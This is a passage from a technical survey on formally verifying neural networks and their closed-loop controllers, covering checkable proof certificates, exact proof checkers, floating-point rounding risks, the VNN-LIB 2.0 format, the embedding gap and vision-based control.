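The neural certificates of the previous section, like most of the earlier proofs, depend on a solver's answer of "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists. A counterexample is easy to check, but an "unsatisfiable" answer normally comes with no evidence, and a bug or a rounding error can make it wrong. In the annual competition, such a mistake usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

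Proving the verifier itself correct would solve this, but *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac et al., 2024) describes that as close to infeasible for a program as complex as Marabou. Developers of SAT and SMT solvers had the same difficulty, so they made the solver write down a proof of each answer, which a much simpler program then checks. For linear constraints, such a proof is a list of numbers.

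### Two certificates for the tank

Farkas' lemma says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply them by suitable non-negative weights and add them up to get a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. Any solution to the inequalities would also satisfy their weighted sum, so weights that give a contradiction are a certificate that no solution exists. Finding these weights can take a solver a long time, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

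The tank controller drains v = y₁ − y₂, where y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5). Can v be 0.6 or more? The triangle relaxation allows v to reach 0.75, so it has solutions and no single certificate can answer the question. We have to split on neuron 1:

- **Neuron 1 active.** Here y₁ = x, so the query requires x − y₂ ≥ 0.6. Neuron 2 always satisfies y₂ ≥ x − 0.5. Adding the two gives x ≥ x + 0.1, or 0 ≥ 0.1.
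- **Neuron 1 inactive.** Here y₁ = 0, so the query requires −y₂ ≥ 0.6. Neuron 2 always satisfies y₂ ≥ 0. Adding the two gives 0 ≥ 0.6.

All the weights are 1. Since neuron 1 is either active or inactive at every level, the split and the two sums form a complete proof. Checking the proof doesn't require knowing how the solver found the weights or why it split on neuron 1.

### Proof trees in Marabou

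In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou to write such proofs. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could do this. Each proof is a tree, with a split at every branching point and a list of weights at every leaf.

Marabou stores its constraints as equations, with lower and upper bounds on each variable, so a leaf needs one weight per equation. In the tank example, let a₁ and a₂ be the amounts by which each neuron's output exceeds its weighted sum. When neuron 1 is active, the equations add up to v − a₁ + a₂ = 0.5. But v is at least 0.6, a₁ is 0 and a₂ is never negative, so the left side is at least 0.6 and cannot equal 0.5.

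Some of the bounds that Marabou derives between splits don't follow from linear equations. For example, if a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is at most 0, its output is 0. The proof records each such step as a lemma, with the rule that Marabou applied and the weights that justify the starting bound. Marabou has eight of these rules for ReLU neurons.

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned "unsatisfiable" for 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected only 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries, which left 97 queries with complete proofs. Isac and colleagues then gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's results were therefore correct, even though some of the weights in its proofs were wrong. SMT solvers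 had done badly on whole ACAS Xu queries in the Reluplex tests, but they can handle the small pieces that remain after many splits.

Writing the proofs increased the running time by an average of 5.7%, and checking them usually took less time than solving the queries. The true increase is probably larger, because Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening components that couldn't yet produce proofs. Marabou also simplifies each query before the proof begins, so the checker can't detect an error in that step. In 2024, Wu and colleagues reported that proof production still supported only some of Marabou's features.

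### How large the proofs become

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a proof depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Isac and colleagues point out that no proof format can give every "unsatisfiable" answer a polynomial-size proof unless NP equals coNP, which is a major open question.

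Many proofs can still be made much smaller. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, found that most of the lemmas Marabou stores are not used in the final contradictions. Their method keeps the lemmas that each leaf uses, directly or through other lemmas, and deletes the rest. It also removes lemmas that a leaf uses but does not need. For example, if a sum gives 0 ≥ 2 and a lemma contributes 1 of the 2, removing the lemma leaves 0 ≥ 1, which is still a contradiction.

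The table shows averages before and after this reduction. Size is the number of weight lists in a proof, and times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking before | Checking after | Solving before | Solving after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 | 7.8 | 266 | 295 |
| cersyve | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 | 2.6 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| CORA | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 | 1,278 | 1,583 |
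| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 60.9 | 59.7 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 14.9 |

With 16 gigabytes of memory, the old version solved 123 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. A simpler variant, which only deletes unused lemmas, never ran out of memory. It solved 151 queries and exceeded the five-hour limit on the other 29. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled every ACAS Xu instance within two minutes, but on different hardware and without writing proofs.

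Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scaled reasonably well. Among these, the largest ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and the largest CORA network has 1,750. The *cersyve* networks, which contain learned safety certificates, have at most 198. Marabou produced proofs for five of the six true *cersyve* properties and ran out of memory on the sixth.

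*PICID* (2025) translates Marabou's proofs into Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs, so checkers written by other groups can read them. Marabou tests each list of weights before recording it. If a list fails the test, Marabou marks that case for an external solver with more stable arithmetic, which can repair the proof or expose a real mistake. *PICID* also uses the proofs to learn clauses from failed cases, as NeuralSAT does, which can help the search.

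### A checker with its own proof

A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that the checker should meet a higher standard than the verifier and ideally be proved sound itself. Marabou's original checker didn't meet this standard because it was an ordinary C++ program that used rounded arithmetic.

Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker, Imarabou, in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Imandra calculates with exact numbers of any length. This doesn't require the solver's weights to be exact. Suppose the solver returns 1 and 0.999 for the first tank certificate instead of 1 and 1. The sum is then

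0.001x − 0.001y₂ ≥ 0.1005.

Since x is at most 1 and y₂ is never negative, the left side is at most 0.001, so the contradiction remains. If the weights were too inaccurate, the checker would reject them. A rounding error by the solver can therefore invalidate a proof, but it can't make an exact checker accept an invalid one.

Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that if a weighted sum of the linear constraints is contradictory, the constraints have no solution. They needed only this easy direction of Farkas' lemma, because a checker never has to find the weights. They also proved that each ReLU split covers all cases and that all eight tightening rules are valid. They did not combine these results into a theorem that the whole program accepts only correct proofs, and left that for future work.

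The exact checker was also slow. On 90 queries about a robot's navigation network, it agreed with the C++ checker every time but took about 106 seconds per proof instead of 0.05. Marabou took only about 0.92 seconds to find each answer. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to data structures they chose to make the program easier to verify.

In earlier work by the same group, *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) presented an Imandra library for defining neural networks inside the prover, so that a proof about a network can become part of a larger verification effort.

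Proof assistants such as Rocq could use certificates too. Vancomycert had to add Marabou's answer to Rocq as an axiom. Desmartin and colleagues cite existing formal proofs of Farkas' lemma in Isabelle, ACL2 and Coq (now Rocq). If Rocq also had a checker for Marabou's splits and lemmas, a certificate could replace the axiom.

### Certificates from branch-and-bound

The fastest verifiers use bound propagation instead of simplex, but they too produce evidence that a program could check. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies verifiers by this evidence. Some find a solution to a dual problem. Others split the input space into finitely many regions and bound the output on each, or show that no combination of active and inactive neurons is possible. Still others pass an enclosure forward through the layers. Several tools combine these methods.

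For a tool like α,β-CROWN, a proof could list each case with its slopes α and multipliers β. A checker could then compute each bound once and skip the many gradient steps that led to it. In the tank example, slope 1 for neuron 2 gives v ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 when neuron 1 is active, and slope 0 gives v ≤ 0 when it is inactive. These bounds contain the same information as the two Farkas certificates. In a larger network, the checker would also have to confirm the ranges of the hidden neurons, and exact arithmetic over a huge number of cases could take longer than the original search.

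Verifiers that give probabilities are harder to certify. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that the newer ones lack proof certificates and that checking such certificates will require formal libraries for probability theory. It suggests Rocq's Mathematical Components library as a starting point.

### When the network itself rounds

An exact checker can show that a statement about a network holds for real numbers. But a computer that runs the network usually stores each number in 32 bits, with about seven significant digits, and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In this format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first, because it rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, but gives 1 if it subtracts first.

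This can turn a verified controller into an unsafe one. Suppose someone adds the term

ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸ − x

to the output of the tank controller. For real numbers between −1 and 1, the term is always 0, so every proof about the original controller still holds. In 32-bit arithmetic, x + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸, and if the computer works from left to right, the term becomes −x. At x = 1, the controller then outputs −0.5 instead of 0.5. The tank gains water, and its level rises to 1.5, outside the invariant [−1, 1].

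Researchers have found such failures in practice. Desmartin et al. and Isac et al. both cite *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) as evidence that rounding can make a verifier unsound. An attacker who supplies a network could exploit this, so a certificate about real numbers isn't enough if the network comes from an untrusted source.

### Tolerances, margins and whole numbers

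Lomuscio and Maganti already dealt with rounding in their 2017 encoding. They gave every neuron a variable ε ≥ 0 and loosened two of its constraints, here with the binary variable d equal to 1 when the neuron is inactive:

- y ≥ z − ε
- y ≤ z + M·d + ε

The solver minimises the sum of all the ε values, subject to a limit of 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁴ for networks with binary inputs. The minimum is 0 if the original constraints have an exact solution, but the solver also reports a near-solution if that is all they have. A result of "no solution" therefore rules out slightly inaccurate runs as well as exact ones.

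However, the tolerance is too small to cover all rounding errors. In the pole-balancing example, the score for pushing right has to exceed the score for pushing left by 100, so at least one score must be 50 or more in absolute value. Near 50, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 4 × 10⁻⁶ apart. Rounding a single value can therefore cause an error of almost 2 × 10⁻⁶, twice the tolerance for the entire network. The required lead of 100 makes it unlikely that rounding affected the results, but the encoding doesn't rule it out.

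A more reliable method is to calculate how large the error can be. The original tank controller performs two subtractions on numbers no larger than 1.5, and the rounding error in each subtraction is less than 10⁻⁷. In exact arithmetic, its output never exceeds 0.5, so its computed output stays far below 0.6. For the manipulated controller, the same calculation shows that adding 10⁸ can alone cause an error of 4, which reveals the danger. A verifier can also keep its own bounds valid despite rounding by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down.

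The system proof can also allow for some error, as Teuber, Lohar and Beckert's proof for cruise control did. The error allowed in that proof is far larger than ordinary rounding errors in a small network, but rounding errors in a network built like the manipulated tank controller could still exceed it.

Integer arithmetic avoids rounding errors, provided the numbers fit in the available bits. Neural model checking, for example, uses integer weights, so the solver analyses exactly the function that serves as the proof.

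### Cheaper proofs for ordinary software

All these methods use an unreliable program to search for a proof and a reliable one to check it. The same approach has made AI models useful for proving software correct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense in a proof, because a small checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann expected this to make formal verification much cheaper.

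Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The company's AI model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a formal verification company. Such work had previously taken experts years, which made it impractical for most software.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to provoke crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs concern the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler, but they assume a model of the RISC-V processor and the Linux environment.

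*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), adds that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. It separately proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format, which is a much stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash.

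A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux program for x86 processors, including its standard library. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V but far more common in practice. AI models again did much of the work, guided by human experts.

Even when proofs are easy to produce, someone still has to choose the right theorem to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells help with these, but the wrongly encoded Aurora property in whiRL supports their point.

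If software proofs took less work, researchers could complete the correctness proof of a neural network checker like Imarabou. They could also prove how the compiled code that runs a network relates to the real-number function that a verifier analyses. That second theorem would have to bound the difference between the computed output and the exact one, and the proof about the surrounding system would have to allow for that difference. Proving only that the code never crashes wouldn't be enough, because the manipulated tank controller doesn't crash either.

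## What the cases share and what still separates the fields

Nine approaches from the preceding sections differ first of all in what they prove:

| Approach | Where the network sits | Environment | Property | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex and MILP encodings | Alone | None | Linear conditions on inputs and outputs | One evaluation |
| α,β-CROWN | Alone | None | Linear conditions on inputs and outputs | One evaluation |
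| VenMAS | Controller | Fixed list of piecewise-linear successors | Bounded CTL | Fixed number of steps |
| whiRL 2.0 | Controller | Linear constraints with "and", "or", "not" | Safety and liveness | k steps, sometimes unlimited |
| OvertPoly and CLIPPER | Controller | Nonlinear equations in discrete steps | Reach a goal, avoid unsafe states | Fixed number of steps |
| Formula as a network | Controller, often also the system model | Linear or ReLU model | STL | Fixed number of steps |
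| VerSAILLE | Controller | Differential equations | Safety, through a contract | Unlimited |
| Neural model checking | The proof itself | Digital circuit | LTL | Unlimited |
| Marabou with proofs | Alone | None | Linear conditions on inputs and outputs | One evaluation |

They also differ in how they prove it. The sizes are those of the largest networks in the tests described earlier.

| Approach | Solver | Complete? | Largest network | Checkable proof? |
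|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex and MILP encodings | Simplex with splits, or a MILP solver | Yes | 300 ReLUs (Reluplex), 107,496 (MILP) | No |
| α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation, branch-and-bound | Yes, for ReLU networks | 107,496 ReLUs | No |
| VenMAS | MILP solver | Yes, up to the step limit | Nine networks of 100 ReLUs | No |
| whiRL 2.0 | Marabou | Only for k steps | Most target systems have under 400 neurons | No |
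| OvertPoly and CLIPPER | MILP solver; bound propagation with branch-and-bound | No | 500 ReLUs, plus one larger camera-based controller | No |
| Formula as a network | Star sets | In exact mode | 915 layers, counting every copy | No |
| VerSAILLE | KeYmaera X, nnenum, an SMT solver | For the contract check, on piecewise-linear networks | 270 ReLUs | For the physical system only |
| Neural model checking | Gradient descent or a MILP solver, then an SMT solver | No | 13 hidden neurons in most tests | The network is a certificate, but its SMT check leaves no proof |
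| Marabou with proofs | Simplex with splits | Yes | 1,750 ReLUs | Yes |

All nine cases turn a claim into a search for a counterexample, and nearly all use linear constraints or linear bounds in that search. None gives exact answers about a large network over unlimited time. In the cases with large networks, the network runs only once. VenMAS gives exact answers about a loop, but only up to a step limit. VerSAILLE and neural model checking cover unlimited time, but they first need an invariant or a ranking function, found by a person or through training.

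A loop is harder to verify than a single network because the error of each step enters the next one. Unrolling the loop also copies the network at every step, but the number of neurons doesn't appear to be the main difficulty. Unicycle's controller has 500 ReLUs and acts 50 times, which makes 25,000 neurons in total, while α,β-CROWN needs about two seconds per image on a classifier with 107,496. Few neurons are undecided in either case. In CLIPPER's first pass over Unicycle, only seven of the 500 were undecided.

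A contract avoids the copies, but it has to hold everywhere in the invariant. Over such a wide region, the verifier can determine in advance whether a neuron is active or inactive for far fewer neurons. The two safe aircraft networks in the VerSAILLE tests have only 270 ReLUs each, yet verifying them took 17 and 21 minutes.

Proofs that an independent program can check are the rarest feature in the table. Marabou produces them for networks and KeYmaera X for physical systems, but no case yet has a single such proof covering both the network and the system. Vancomycert comes closest, with a Rocq theorem that takes Marabou's result as an axiom.

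### Small controllers and large networks

Sasaki and colleagues call the controllers in the 2026 closed-loop competition fairly simple. None has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The spacecraft docking controller, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, has about 68,000 weights and biases. The largest image classifier in the 2025 network competition has 138 million, about 2,000 times as many.

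*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar situation for networks in isolation. Specialised solvers can verify some properties of networks with up to millions of neurons. Without such solvers, interactive theorem provers such as Rocq have verified networks of a few hundred neurons. Networks in use often have millions or billions of parameters.

The gap does little harm for many controllers. A controller for a car with four state variables doesn't need a million neurons, and the learned controllers that whiRL targets are small because they have to be fast. The gap matters when the network takes camera images as input or when someone wants to use a large general-purpose model as the controller.

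The closed-loop tools also have trouble with small networks that act often. In the cart-pole benchmark, the controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which is 500 decisions compared with 50 in Unicycle. Only CORA verified it, after shrinking the initial range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original size, which leaves about 2.6% of the initial states. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the bounds too loose.

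Recent progress on these benchmarks has been in speed. The 2026 competition reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the list of verified, falsified and unknown instances hardly changed. JuliaReach improved the most, with its time on one double pendulum problem falling from 40 minutes to 14.

### A common format for networks, plain text for loops

Network verifiers can compete on equal terms because they read the same files. Kaulen and colleagues describe the two formats the competition defines, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for specifications. A VNN-LIB file lists constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, and the verifier searches for an input that meets them all.

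The first version of VNN-LIB had serious faults. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, point out that it had no formal definition of its syntax, so solvers implemented incompatible variants. It allowed only one network, with one input and one output. Users who needed two copies of a network had to merge them into a single file, so the verifier analysed a different file from the one in use and couldn't share bounds between the copies. The format was also long-winded. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, stating the robustness of one image classifier takes a single line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

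Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025. It supports several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs per network, and conditions on hidden layers. For the tank, whose controller drains u(x) at level x, a query about two steps could read as follows:

- Declare a network f with input x₀ and output u₀.
- Declare a second network, equal to f, with input x₁ and output u₁.
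- Require −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1, x₁ = x₀ − u₀ and x₁ − u₁ > 0.

The query has no solution, which proves that the level is at or below the mark after two steps. Because the query declares the networks equal, a solver can apply what it derives about one copy to the other. A weaker label, "isomorphic", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a controller before and after retraining.

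Each variable now has a number type, such as a 32-bit floating-point number. Most solvers reason about real numbers, though, and a strict standard would have excluded them. Roy and colleagues therefore added a special type, "real". Anyone who uses it in a query accepts that the answer may be wrong for the rounded arithmetic of an actual computer. The manipulated tank controller is an example of this risk, since it is safe in real arithmetic but unsafe in 32-bit arithmetic.

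The new version also has a formal semantics, a rule that gives every query an exact mathematical meaning. This was difficult because a query's meaning depends on the ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Its entire description of the convolution operator, which most image classifiers use, is that it takes an input and a filter "and computes the output". A working group began to define a subset of ONNX in 2024 but has not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues worked around the missing semantics by listing what any network format must define, such as its number types and the function each network computes, and stating the standard's semantics in terms of that list. They checked the whole standard for consistency in the proof assistant Agda.

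The definition still can't be more exact than the network format. For example, ONNX doesn't fix the order of additions, which affects rounding. As for uptake, VNN-LIB's solver database installs each registered verifier and records which features of the new version the verifier reports supporting.

VNN-LIB 2.0 is not a format for closed loops. It has no operators for time, so a query about 50 steps needs 50 declarations, and a claim about unlimited time needs an invariant. It also has no quantifiers for combining "on all paths" with "on some path". Its only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the sine in a pendulum's equation would have to go inside a network file.

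The organisers of the closed-loop competition share the equations of motion as MATLAB functions and the specifications as a plain text file. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard like VNN-LIB for closed-loop systems, and perhaps a single file that also records how the controller connects to the system and how often it acts.

### From metres to network inputs

Even with a perfect format, a proof about a network and a proof about a system may use different quantities. Daggitt and colleagues illustrate this with a car on a straight road that is 6 metres wide, so its position must stay within 3 metres of the centre. A sideways wind changes by at most 1 per step, and a sensor measures the position with an error of at most 0.25. From the last two readings, s₀ and s₁, a network computes a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The condition on the network is

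|c + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25 whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

A short calculation shows why this is enough. Let p₀ and p₁ be the last two positions. If neither the wind nor the velocity changed, the car would move by p₁ − p₀ again, to 2p₁ − p₀. The controller adds c, and the change in the wind adds at most 1. Using the readings instead of the positions adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. Daggitt and colleagues proved this in Agda by induction, so it holds for any number of steps.

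But the network doesn't receive metres. Like most networks, it works best on inputs between 0 and 1, so the program first converts each reading s to a = (s + 4)/8. The condition that a network verifier has to check is

|c + 16a₁ − 8a₀ − 4| < 1.25 whenever a₀ and a₁ are between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

Nobody would recognise this as a rule about a road. Daggitt and colleagues call the missing link between the two conditions the *embedding gap*. A complete proof needs three parts:

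1. Any controller that meets the condition in metres keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that meets the converted condition also meets the one in metres.
3. This particular network meets the converted condition.

Theorem provers are good at the first part and network verifiers at the third, but neither suits the second when a network has thousands of inputs. Engineers usually write the condition separately for each tool and trust that the versions agree. Vehicle, the language that Vancomycert used, lets engineers write the condition once, in metres, along with the conversion. Its compiler produces the query for the network verifier, the statement for the theorem prover and an objective for training the network.

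Some conversions lose information whatever language is used. For example, a network may represent "no" and "yes" as 0 and 1. Requiring each such input to be exactly 0 or 1 makes the verifier consider separate cases, which becomes very slow when there are many of these inputs. Users therefore often allow every value from 0 to 1, but the verifier may then return a counterexample with an input of 0.97, which represents neither "no" nor "yes".

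### One pendulum, opposite verdicts

Two tools can be given the same specification and still analyse different systems. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the pendulum starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian between 0.5 and 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this property, while immrax found a run that is still outside the range after 0.5 seconds.

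The analyses cover different versions of the system, and none of them is mistaken. The benchmark's controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between. immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, so it analysed a version with a continuous controller. *Closing the Loop* used a third version, in which the pendulum itself moves in Euler steps, and the specification is also false for that version.

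In the tank example, such a change reverses the verification result. At a level of 0.3, the controller sets the drain to 0.3. If it holds this value for one unit of time, the level reaches exactly 0. If it instead adjusts the drain continuously, the outflow shrinks with the level, which is 0.3·e⁻ᵗ after time t and never reaches 0. The property "eventually x ≤ 0" is therefore true of the first system and false of the second.

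Disagreements between tools over how to model time are easy to resolve when a report describes each tool's assumptions, but they become dangerous if an engineer applies a proof from one tool to a controller built for a different time model. A machine-readable file stating each benchmark's control period would let a tool reject benchmarks it can't represent.

### A speed limit that isn't linear

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another one and has to slow down as it gets closer. For 40 seconds, it must satisfy

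speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

This benchmark's equations of motion are linear, which makes them simpler than Unicycle's. But its safety condition is nonlinear, because speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, and no other benchmark in the competition has a nonlinear safety condition. No tool has verified the benchmark, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety condition.

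A second reason may be that the initial states leave little margin. In the worst corner, the spacecraft is at a distance of 99 and has a speed of 0.396, while the limit there is 0.403, so the margin is less than 2%. Linear constraints can approximate the limit by replacing the circle of allowed velocities with a polygon inside it, but even a 16-sided polygon can lower the limit by 1.9% in some directions, slightly more than the margin.

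JuliaReach proved the condition with the initial velocities halved. The initial speed is then at most 0.198, which is below the limit at any distance. But CORA's computed set of states grew out of control even though simulated runs looked stable, and a linear condition wouldn't have prevented that.

Tools often handle each feature of a system separately but not in combination. Mosaic, the companion method to VerSAILLE, accepts polynomial conditions, and adding a variable for the distance would make the docking condition polynomial. But Mosaic guarantees an answer only for piecewise-linear networks, and the docking controller uses tanh, a smooth function.

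### No formula for what a camera sees

Every closed-loop proof so far begins with a known relation between the system's state and the network's input. The tank's controller receives the level x. If it received a photograph of the tank instead, the contract x − 1 ≤ u ≤ x + 1 would still describe safe behaviour, but verification would also require a description of which photographs can occur at level x, under any lighting and with any dirt on the lens. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes the problem to the lack of an analytical model for cameras, and *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) adds that safety properties are hard to define for images.

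Local robustness doesn't fill the gap, because a robust network can still be wrong about a photograph, and the property covers only pictures close to one in the dataset.

Researchers have tried several ways around this, mainly for runway landing and lane tracking. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) lists approximate models of the perception network, automatically derived contracts for it, simplified networks, and geometric models of how the image forms. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes by sonar. Its developers verified the networks that interpret the sonar images and, separately, some aspects of the closed loop.

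Another way is to train a second network to imitate the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a network that turns a state into an image. It also takes some extra inputs, called latents, which account for differences between images of the same state. The method joins this artificial camera to the controller and the equations of motion, divides the initial states into cells, and treats each cell as follows:

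1. It simulates many combinations of initial states and latents to look for a violation.
2. It bounds the images that the artificial camera can produce from the current states with any allowed latents, then the controller's actions on those images, and finally the next states.
3. It refines cells that remain open, and can also analyse several steps together or work backwards.

The bounds come from an existing verifier for single networks, extended to loops. A proof therefore covers infinitely many images, but only those the artificial camera can generate. If the real camera faces a low sun and no training image showed one, the proof doesn't apply.

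Learned models of physical systems have the same weakness, but a verifier can bound their error by comparing them with the true equations. A camera has no such equations, so the error can only be estimated from samples. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, the artificial camera also loosens the bounds at every step, so the paper's method splits the set of initial states so that the two halves lead the controller to the most different actions.

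### What earlier surveys cover

Earlier surveys mostly stay within one field. Kwiatkowska and Zhang cover guarantees for individual network decisions, stated as preconditions and postconditions. *Model checking deep neural networks* (2025) describes itself as the first review focused on model checking of networks. It compares 12 works by their models, specification languages and tools, but it includes none of the nine approaches above and deliberately excludes theorem proving.

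Xiang and colleagues covered a broader range of work in 2018, from intelligent control to reachability, but nearly all the tools compared here are newer. They thought it unrealistic to ever verify every part of an autonomous system, and expected more from monitors that step in while the system runs. The 2026 survey by Manganaris and colleagues comes closest to joining the fields. It covers both training robot controllers from formal specifications and verifying them afterwards, for several kinds of temporal property. Because it is about robots, it does not cover learned controllers in computer networks or neural certificates for circuits.

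The separation is partly social. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* reports on a meeting of two workshop communities, one from formal methods and one from robotics and software agents. The formal methods community often lacked industrial-size case studies, and members of the robotics and agents community tended not to know the current formal methods.

### One tool or several with clean interfaces

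*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* lists five things a verification tool should offer: a precise semantics, a way to bridge the embedding gap, guarantees for the network as it actually runs, proof certificates, and support for training. By its count, Vehicle offers three, α,β-CROWN offers none, and no existing tool offers all five. The paper considers two remedies.

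The first is a single programming language for training the network, running it, specifying it and proving it correct. Its type system could express the specification as a type, so the ordinary type checker would also check the proof. Nobody would have to translate between tools, and the embedding gap would shrink to conversions that the programmer has to state and prove. But such a language would have to replace established tools for training and verification, and checking such detailed types quickly is still an open problem. The paper therefore regards this as the ideal, but for now recommends one specification language with a compiler that hands each task to an existing tool. Each tool would have a formally specified interface and, where possible, return a certificate. This design would leave one item on the list open, the guarantee for the network as it actually runs.

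Recent closed-loop tools use an integrated design for a different reason, to gain precision. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* treats the controller and one step of the system as a single function, so that the verifier bounds both together. CROWN-Reach and CLIPPER build on the same family of methods. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes how CORA uses the same kind of sets for single networks and closed loops. Separate programs can lose precision when they exchange too little information, as in the tank example, where the network verifier passed on only the range of u. They could avoid that loss by exchanging linear bounds on u in terms of x.

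Interfaces have the better record for proofs over unlimited time. VerSAILLE could reuse an aircraft contract that others had proved years before, and a retrained network needs only a new network check. A contract doesn't depend on the network verifier, so engineers can choose the verifier that best suits their network. CAISAR, a platform that translates one specification for many verifiers, makes this easier. But someone has to find a contract, and a wrong translation at the interface can invalidate the whole result, as the wrongly encoded Aurora property did.

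An integrated tool is usually the better choice for a short manoeuvre from a small set of initial states, because it needs no invariant and the bounds stay tight. A contract is worth the effort when a system runs for years while its network changes. A shared file format for closed loops would help in both cases, since users have to specify how often the controller acts even in an integrated tool.
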